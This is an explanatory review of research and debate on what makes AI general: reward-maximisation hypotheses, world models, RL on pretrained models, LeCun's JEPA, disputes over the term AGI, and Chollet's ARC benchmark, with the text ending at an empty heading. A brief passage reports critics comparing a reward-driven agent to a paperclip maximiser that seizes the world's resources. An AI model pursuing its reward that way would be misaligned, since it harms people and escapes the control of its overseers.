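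*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. An agent may choose its actions partly at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half, since otherwise it could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. It also has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem states. The result extends to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings, but only because the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need a complete model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adapts the guarantee to individual transitions, because a real agent may be competent in only some parts of its environment.

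Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who argued that a robot could use the world itself as its model. Brooks's robots do not contradict the theorem, because each pursued only a few simple goals. The theorem implies that an engineer who kept adding abilities to such a robot would eventually build a world model into it, deliberately or not.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not show that the agent has a compact or well-organised encoding. Block's gigantic table, if it listed the best action for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem connects the objective-based definition with knowledge of the environment, but not with a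 representation that makes new tasks easier to learn. Limits on memory make a shared encoding likely in practice, but the theorem does not assume them.

### Whether a world model makes an agent general

The converse would be that any system with an accurate world model can achieve many goals. In principle, an agent could use such a model to work out good actions for any well-defined goal in its environment without further experience. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why systems trained on a limited set of tasks can sometimes do others.

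In practice, the agent also needs a way to plan. The rules of chess are a perfect model of how the board changes, but someone who has learned only the rules will lose to any experienced player. Checking every possible continuation would take far too long, as it would for AIXI. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know its environment well and still perform badly because it plans badly.

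A system may also have knowledge but no goals to apply it to. Othello-GPT encodes the board accurately, but it learned from random games and predicts legal moves, whether good or bad. It would need a search procedure or further training to become a strong player.

A model that is sufficient for every goal in one environment may fail when the environment changes. Suppose that the pressure in a boiler and the reading on its gauge always change together. An agent that knows which valves to turn can achieve any possible combination of the two without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. If someone then fits a faulty gauge, the agent needs to know which causes which, and its model does not contain that information.

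## Reward or world models as the route to generality, 2021–2026

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a model of its environment. Their theorem holds regardless of how the agent acquired that model, so engineers still had to decide what to train first. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who invented several standard reinforcement learning methods, expected an agent to acquire a world model, and everything else it needed, by learning to obtain reward. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wanted to train the world model first, through self-supervised learning, and give it goals afterwards. Silver, Sutton and LeCun have since founded companies to pursue their ideas.

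### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Researchers usually study perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence separately, with a different measure of success for each, but the squirrel uses them all for one purpose. Silver and colleagues propose that all intelligence works this way, as a means of obtaining reward.

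An engineer can produce almost any single ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a program a point for each photograph it identifies correctly. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that abilities will appear even though nobody rewards them, and that almost any reward will do. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually run a company. The difficulty comes from the world. With the same reward in an empty room with a pebble dispenser, the agent would only have to learn to press a button.

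The argument assumes that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for obtaining almost any reward. Behaviour that obtains the most reward must therefore display those abilities, and an agent that keeps improving through trial and error should acquire them. Most of this is close to true by definition. If bluffing helps a squirrel keep its nuts, for example, a squirrel that is as good as possible at keeping them will bluff. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it lacked specific evidence. However, the claim that an agent will acquire these abilities through trial and error is a real prediction about learning. Silver and colleagues did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and accepted that their best examples, including AlphaZero, were far narrower than animals.

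"Reward Is Enough" argues that prediction alone would not be enough, because it gives a system no principle for choosing actions. The paper also argues that a system that imitates people is limited mostly to what people already do, just as a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would not show how to build a nut harvester.

The hypothesis modifies the objective-based definition. Legg and Hutter scored an agent across many environments, each with its own goal, whereas Silver and colleagues needed only one environment and one reward, because a sufficiently complicated life contains many subgoals. They argued that an agent also has to generalise within that one environment, without moving between labelled tasks. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may come across a new tree every day and has to apply what it learned from earlier trees.

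"Reward is enough" leaves the agent's internal design open, except that the agent has limited memory and must act in real time. These limits rule out Block's gigantic table of replies, and they mean the agent can't store everything it might ever need to know. An agent born in the Arctic has to learn about ice and polar bears, and one born in Africa about savannah and lions. On this account, a useful representation is a by-product of seeking reward with limited resources.

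### Whether a single number can express every goal

Reward in standard reinforcement learning is a scalar, a single number at each step. Silver and colleagues thought this number could combine several aims, for instance as a weighted sum. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agreed that a scalar reward could produce learning and imitation. For most other abilities they preferred a vector, a list with a separate number for each aim.

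One of their objections is that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. In this invented example, a cleaning robot has three possible routines.

| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub all day | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Stay switched off | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Sweep gently | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many households would choose gentle sweeping. But it scores 4 under any pair of weights that add up to 1, and one of the other routines always scores at least 5.

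This is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against scalar rewards. An engineer could reward the robot with the lower of its two scores, which gives gentle sweeping 4 and the others 0. Vamplew and colleagues also point to preferences in which one aim has absolute priority, so that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can express this exactly if both vary continuously, but one can if safety comes in a few distinct grades and speed has an upper limit, which is probably close enough for most purposes.

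Their objection about changing goals is more serious. Suppose a courier robot can take two routes, one that uses 10 minutes and 2 units of electricity and another that uses 14 minutes and 1 unit. It tries to minimize the number of minutes plus the price of the electricity. When a unit costs 1, the totals are 12 and 15, so the quicker route is better. When a unit costs 5, the totals are 20 and 19, so the slower route is better. A robot that learned each route's time and electricity use separately can switch immediately when the price changes, but one that learned only the totals has to try both routes again.

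Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent receives more than its reward. They expected effective agents to learn from all their observations, so a robot with a clock and an electricity meter could record time and electricity use separately even if its reward was a single number. That seems right, but then the robot copes with the new price because it has a good model of its surroundings, and the reward alone would not have given it that flexibility.

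Vamplew and colleagues also disputed the squirrel example. Evolution may favour only reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours. Even if the brain compares all these drives on a single scale, their relative weights change, since food matters more to a hungry animal. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that an agent pursuing one reward could develop such drives by itself, but they thought engineers would find it easier to build them in. In their view, calling a squirrel a survival maximiser neither explains how its drives work nor helps anyone design a reward that would make an agent behave like one.

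Glukhov (2022), in another reply called *Reward is not enough*, compared the hypothesis to the economists' picture of people as pure profit-seekers. Vamplew and colleagues worried more about its consequences. They compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. If almost any reward can produce general intelligence, a badly chosen one can too. Silver and colleagues had not discussed this or suggested which reward would be safe.

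### Learning from experience instead of human data

By 2025, language models were far more general than AlphaZero, although their training had begun with prediction rather than reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) accepted this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They described the 2010s as an era of simulation, in which agents became very good at closed problems with exact rewards but could not handle open-ended ones. In their account, training on human data then gave agents breadth but took away their ability to discover things for themselves. They expected the next generation of agents to have both.

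Silver and Sutton thought that imitating humans could take AI only so far. High-quality human data was running out, and it doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved. Imitation also preserves mistakes. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing them against the world.

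"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, as its main example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn throughout their lives from "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action causes. Many language models had learned from people who judged answers without seeing the consequences. An expert can guess from a recipe whether a cake will be good, but someone has to taste the cake to find out. An agent that depends on the expert's guesses cannot discover a good recipe that the expert would reject.

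They also revised the idea of one fixed reward, since an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would make a poor assistant. They proposed a second network that calculates a reward from the user's requests and data from the environment. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness", or use exam results for "help me learn Spanish". User feedback would correct the network when its rewards were poorly chosen.

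The agent would still maximize a single number, but the meaning of that number would change with the user's goal. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues' objection. Much of the system's generality would then depend on the reward network, which would have to encode knowledge of fitness, Spanish and anything else people might request. Pretraining on human data is the obvious way to supply that knowledge.

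### Sutton's claim that language models lack goals

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models have none. When Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this was not a real goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. He added that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. A user's unexpected reply does not change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it.

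Sutton is right about the training objective of a pretrained model, but his claim is weaker for a model later trained with reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out that such models had won gold at the mathematical olympiad, and Sutton accepted that they had in some way been given the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was a special case because its consequences can be calculated, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them. Programming falls somewhere in between. A model that runs its code and reads the error message finds out what happened, and Silver and Sutton had cited such systems as early signs of the new era.

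His distinction between modelling people and modelling the world is also too sharp. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it formed an internal encoding of the board. A system that predicts what people write about bridges may similarly have to represent something about bridges, although the experiments on planetary orbits showed how incomplete such knowledge can be.

Sutton's design for an agent has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component represents the current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action will do. In chess, capturing a piece raises the value function's estimate of the chance of winning, and this increase rewards the move before the game ends. The transition model learns mostly from what the agent observes, with reward as a small but crucial part. Sutton therefore agrees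 with LeCun that an agent should learn a world model by prediction, but his agent would do so while pursuing a reward and would never stop learning.

He told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and did not claim that reinforcement learning had solved the problem. He said that nothing in the usual training methods leads a network to a solution that will also work in new situations. When networks do generalise well, he said, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did.

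Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of preparation will be enough. For example, engineers could create artificial data to train a drone to navigate by echoes, but they would first need experts who knew what realistic echoes were like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, but he objects that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to become attached to it and neglect learning.

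### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further by planning a "superlearner" that will use no pretraining and discover everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs, according to Sequoia's Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut", and predicts that attempts to reach superintelligence through language models will fail.

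Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Three of the six researchers and executives who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II.

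FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from the company. FutureSearch expects the first public result around November 2027 and gives a 51 percent chance that the first headline result will involve games or simulated environments.

Games would be the natural place to start, because a computer can play millions of them quickly. A superlearner would find it much harder to learn chemistry from scratch if each experiment took a day. An agent could perhaps rediscover the laws of motion by experimenting on objects, but it could learn Spanish or tax law only from people. Silver and Sutton would let it learn such things by interacting with people as part of its environment. That is consistent, but slower than learning from text that people have already written.

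### Training pretrained models with checkable rewards

Most AI companies apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from human text. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In a common method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the strength of each adjustment depends on

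advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of five attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The right attempts then have an advantage of 1.22 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.82 and become less likely.

If all five attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem in agents that search for information. It adds a bonus for progress in finding relevant material:

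reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress.

The answer score and the search score both range from 0 to 1, and the search can add a bonus of at most 0.25. Five wrong answers can therefore earn different rewards if some of the searches got closer than others, but a completely right answer always beats a completely wrong one. However, an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search earns 0.85, more than one that scores 0.8 with no credit for its search. Before choosing a bonus size, the researchers tried several on 3,840 stored attempts to see how often such reversals would happen. A weighted sum is workable here only because people can examine the trade-off in advance, which would be much harder for a general assistant with thousands of kinds of task.

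Pretraining makes this process practical because the model already succeeds often enough to earn rewards. A pretrained model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 41 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. An untrained network that would succeed one time in a million has a chance of about five in a million, so it may never receive a reward to learn from. The Atari agent failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on a pretrained model had raised its accuracy on a US mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

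### Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

Training a model with reward can improve its mathematics without making it more general. In 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and the use of tables. They trained models on one subject or a mixture and compared the effects across subjects. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other subjects, but performance in the other three improved substantially only when the training included problems of the same kind.

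The researchers attributed this to models having encountered much more mathematics, programming and science during pretraining. If so, reward can strengthen a broad ability that already exists but is much less effective at extending that ability to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

The same year, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared two ways of training models on mathematics. They first tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other subjects too, while those that imitated solutions often lost general abilities.

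Huan and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that imitation had changed the encodings of unrelated material considerably, whereas reinforcement learning had left them mostly intact. The representation-based definition helps explain the result, because the gains carried over when training preserved an encoding that many tasks shared. This supports using reward to improve a pretrained model, but not dispensing with pretraining.

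Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether such training adds new abilities. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percent after 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time. Afterwards it solves six of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the expected number solved rises from 0.5 to 5.4. With 100 attempts per problem, the expected number solved at least once falls from 9.9 to 6. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

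Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result in 2025 when they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. The trained model could solve some problems that the original failed however many attempts it had. Whether reward only selects from existing abilities therefore seems to depend on the amount of training with reward and the kinds of problems used. All these experiments used fairly small models by current standards, and companies now spend far more on this stage of training.

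### Sutskever on pretraining and the idea of AGI

Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains, even though similar models did extremely well on programming tests.

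He suggested that companies design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to pass. A model trained this way resembles a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student, whose success depended less on practice, to have the better career. The bug example describes the models of 2025, but the comparison is still a reason not to infer general ability from a high score in a subject that developers trained the model for.

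Sutskever also thought that pretraining had influenced what people meant by AGI. The term arose as a contrast to narrow AI. Then pretraining seemed to make models better at almost everything, which encouraged people to imagine AGI as a finished system that could already do every job. He said humans are not AGIs by that standard, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He suggested aiming for something more like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who could learn any job after starting it. This was much the same idea as Nilsson's educable system.

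### LeCun's world models

LeCun agrees with Sutton that predicting text will not be enough, but expects agents to get most of their knowledge from self-supervised learning on video and other sensory data. He does not want them to predict every pixel. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, write that "pixels are not state." They argue that the physical world contains too much detail and randomness to predict at that level, and that what matters is a compact representation of how it changes.

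In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, the car might cover 100 pixels and move predictably while 10,000 pixels of leaves flicker at random. If each unpredicted pixel adds one unit of error, a model that predicts neither the car nor the leaves has an error of 10,100. Learning exactly how the car moves reduces this to 10,000, only about one percent less. An encoder that discards the flicker would leave little to predict except the car.

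LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to reduce

‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖,

which is the distance between a predicted encoding and an actual one. E encodes the current images x, and P predicts the encoding of the later images y, taking into account an action a if there is one. E′, which encodes the later images, is usually a slowly updated copy of E.

This method can fail if the encoder gives the same output for every image, which makes the predictions perfect but the encoding useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to discourage it is to prevent training from adjusting E′ directly, so that the network cannot move the target towards its prediction. Another is to penalise encodings that vary too little from one image to the next.

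A robot can use such a model to plan without a reward for the particular task. It receives a picture of the desired result, predicts the encodings that different sequences of actions would lead to, and takes the first action of the sequence that ends closest to the picture's encoding. It then looks again and makes a new plan.

The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. The researchers pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and it succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that an encoding learned without reward can be used to pursue new goals. However, the tasks were short and simple, and performance depended on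 the camera's position.

LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said at the time that it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. V-JEPA 2 supports the company's approach, but the company did not develop it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument that the errors of language models build up exponentially. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance of getting n steps right is

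(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of finishing without an error is 37 percent for 100 steps and about 0.004 percent for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. But a model can test its code, notice that it fails and correct it, and current agents complete much longer tasks than the formula would predict at realistic error rates.

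### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for abandoning the term AGI. They map existing definitions on two axes. One runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is scope, which might be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then reject the definitions as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess.

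| Definition | Emphasis | Their main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments | Doing | Impossible with finite resources |
| Morris and colleagues: high performance on a wide range of tasks | Doing | Impossible with finite resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Doing | Inconsistent, because human ability is not general |
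| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Learning | Inconsistent, because Chollet grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Doing | Impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The map does not exactly match the objective-based and representation-based definitions, since a tester can measure learning from behaviour alone. But "learning" is close to one half of the representation-based definition, which concerns how little extra training a new task needs. The other half, that a single encoding should serve all tasks, is missing. Goldfeder and colleagues expect good systems to combine several specialised models.

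Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on the claim that humans are specialised. Evolution equipped people to move around, recognise objects and deal with each other, and these abilities seem simple only because everyone has them. People are poor at many other things, and they cannot navigate by echoes as bats do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that he is good at chess in any absolute sense, because ordinary computers play far better.

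They support this with the no-free-lunch theorem and an argument about resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has practically none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They conclude that people should use one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry.

The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but it assumes that all problems are equally likely. The argument about energy has a similar weakness, because it treats the energy each task needs as separate. In Baxter's analysis, related tasks that share an encoding each need far fewer examples than they would alone. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks can help and that unrelated tasks can interfere. How much a system gains from specialising therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common,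 which the theorem cannot establish.

Results support both sides. Gato was worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on Atari. AlphaFold became extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins through a design specific to that problem. In mathematics, however, the specialised AlphaProof helped to win silver at the 2024 olympiad, and a year later general-purpose language models reached gold with proofs written in ordinary language.

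Goldfeder and colleagues also cite models that send each piece of input to selected parts of the network, usually called experts, as evidence that apparently general systems specialise internally. However, these experts share the rest of the network, and when the French company Mistral studied its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no clear division of the experts by subject.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This has an advantage over a fixed list of tests because a developer cannot prepare for every possible new skill.

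The proposal is less of a break with AGI than it appears. "Any task humans can do" is a very broad scope, and many people would call a system that met it general. If the no-free-lunch theorem makes AGI impossible, it is hard to see why SAI would be possible, unless human tasks share enough structure for one system to learn them all. But in that case AGI is also feasible under Hendrycks's and Morris's definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not say how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful, although any test of SAI would have to sample from them.

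### Hassabis's reply

The dispute had become public in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with him. As Goldfeder and colleagues report, Hassabis argued that the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In the same post he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He also thought LeCun's chess example missed something, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

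Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no questions must cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. A machine with 100 bits of memory has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can represent at most 2¹⁰⁰ of those rules. The gap grows rapidly as the number of questions increases.

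This argument shows that no finite system is universal. But it applies to every possible machine, including SAI, so it cannot show that people are more specialised than machines could be. Also, nearly all the rules the machine cannot store are patternless lists of answers, which nobody would want to learn. A person who can learn plumbing, law and chess is still much more general than a chess engine. LeCun and his colleagues are right that "general" should not mean "like a human", but they have not shown that the word is useless for describing how general a system is.

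Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A laptop with unlimited memory could compute anything computable if someone gave it the right program, but that doesn't make it intelligent. The practical question is which things a system can learn with the time and data it has. Hassabis and LeCun are closer on this point than their exchange suggests, since both accept that a real system has to favour some problems over others.

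### Combining reward and world models

The leading language models already combine the two routes. Pretraining gives them a representation that is useful for many tasks, and reinforcement learning then trains them to use it to achieve particular results. Sutton's and LeCun's programmes also have more in common than their criticisms of language models suggest. Sutton's agent includes a learned world model. LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous agent includes a module that scores how undesirable each predicted situation is, and the agent tries to keep this score low, which is equivalent to maximising a reward with the opposite sign.

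Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, explicitly combines a world model with reward. It first learned a world model from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, so that it could predict the effects of its actions. It then practised inside that model, without playing the real game, using reinforcement learning to favour actions that led to reward. When the researchers tested it in Minecraft, it obtained a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in less than one percent of attempts.

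## Measuring generality by how efficiently a system learns, 2019–2026

Sutskever compared his two students by how much practice they needed. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had based a definition of intelligence on the same idea six years earlier. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge.

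Chollet's main example was chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned other difficult things instead. A chess program's skill does not support the same inference, because its engineers may have supplied most of what it needed. AI researchers often complain that critics stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. Chollet replied that the critics have a point, because the engineers showed intelligence in creating the program, which is only the product. On this view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is acquiring new skills across a broad range.

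### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from one to the other. Leaving out some weights, his formula for a single task is

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope.

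| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scope | The range of tasks on which one compares the learners |
| Priors | The relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning |
| Experience | The relevant information it takes in while learning |
| Generalisation difficulty | How much of the task the system's training leaves uncovered, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it) |

Suppose two programs learn a card game and then play it with altered rules. Each wins 80 percent of its games and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The amounts of information below are invented.

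| Learner | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 9,900 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.00004 |
| Program B | 500 | 500 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0004 |

The programs are equally skilled, but B is ten times as intelligent by this measure, even though its designers built more knowledge into it. Writing a complete strategy into A would not raise its score, because the reduction in experience would be offset by an increase in priors. If the test only repeated hands that both programs had practised, both would score 0 however often they won, because the difficulty would be 0.

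This definition differs from the objective-based one because success alone is not enough. Universal intelligence gives an agent the same score whether it learned its behaviour or was built with it. The efficiency-based definition also differs from the representation-based one, since a tester needs to know what went into a system but not how the system encodes it. These last two definitions overlap, because a system with a good shared encoding should need less experience for each new task. But the representation-based definition counts only the extra training for the new task, whereas Chollet's formula counts everything relevant that the system has learned, including in pretraining.

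Chollet based his measures of priors, experience and difficulty on program length, as Legg and Hutter had done for environments, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either. He therefore also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), designed to hold the formula's denominator, priors plus experience, roughly constant.

### A worked ARC puzzle

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. This invented puzzle is smaller than most and uses 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

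| First input | First output | Second input | Second output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 |
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 2 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 2 2 | 0 2 2 2 2 | 4 4 0 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 0 0 |

In the first pair, the blue shape stays and the red one disappears. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the top one, the leftmost one or the larger one. The second pair rules out the first three rules, because its blue shape is at the top left and disappears. The larger shape in the test has five yellow cells, so the answer keeps those and turns the three green cells black.

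The solver needs to know that touching cells of one colour form an object, and how to count. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the test's second version, lists the knowledge that puzzles may assume, including the persistence of objects, simple counting, the pursuit of goals, and basic geometry such as symmetry. No puzzle requires language or facts about history. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a program cannot reuse a rule it learned from another puzzle. The organisers also keep some puzzles secret for official scoring.

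### How the first two versions fell

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, was easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the contest that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024, gives human scores of 97 and 98 percent. Language models made almost no progress on it for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, though it was far more capable at most other things. Chollet would have expected this from systems whose skills came from large amounts of training data.

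That changed in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that Knoop considers this kind of reasoning an advance comparable to the transformer, and puts the cost at roughly $2,000 per puzzle.

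ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles that often combined several rules. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in a talk published by AI Engineer that his team had tested more than 400 people in San Diego. At least some people could solve each puzzle, though not everyone could solve all of them.

By the end of 2025 the best systems were using what ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops. A model proposes a rule, often as a computer program, runs it on the examples and revises it if the outputs are wrong. In the puzzle above, a program that keeps blue shapes would pass on the first pair and fail on the second, and the model could use that failure to work out what to change. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another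 casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) describes how Poetiq reached 75 percent on the public puzzles later in December 2025, using GPT-5.2 at less than $8 per puzzle. Single models soon did better without outside loops, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 percent in June 2026.

ARC Prize concluded that reasoning systems had some real ability to adapt to new problems. It expected them to automate any kind of task for which the underlying model had enough relevant knowledge and a program could check the results. But it found this dependence on knowledge strange, because it thought human reasoning did not have the same limit, and it called for new ideas about how to separate reasoning from knowledge.

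ARC Prize also suspected that models had become familiar with the test. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, without naming the test or any colours, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This suggests that many ARC puzzles were in its training data. Keeping puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but not from training on hundreds of similar ones. ARC Prize thought such training was raising scores, but could not tell by how much or whether the companies had done it deliberately.

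### Games without instructions

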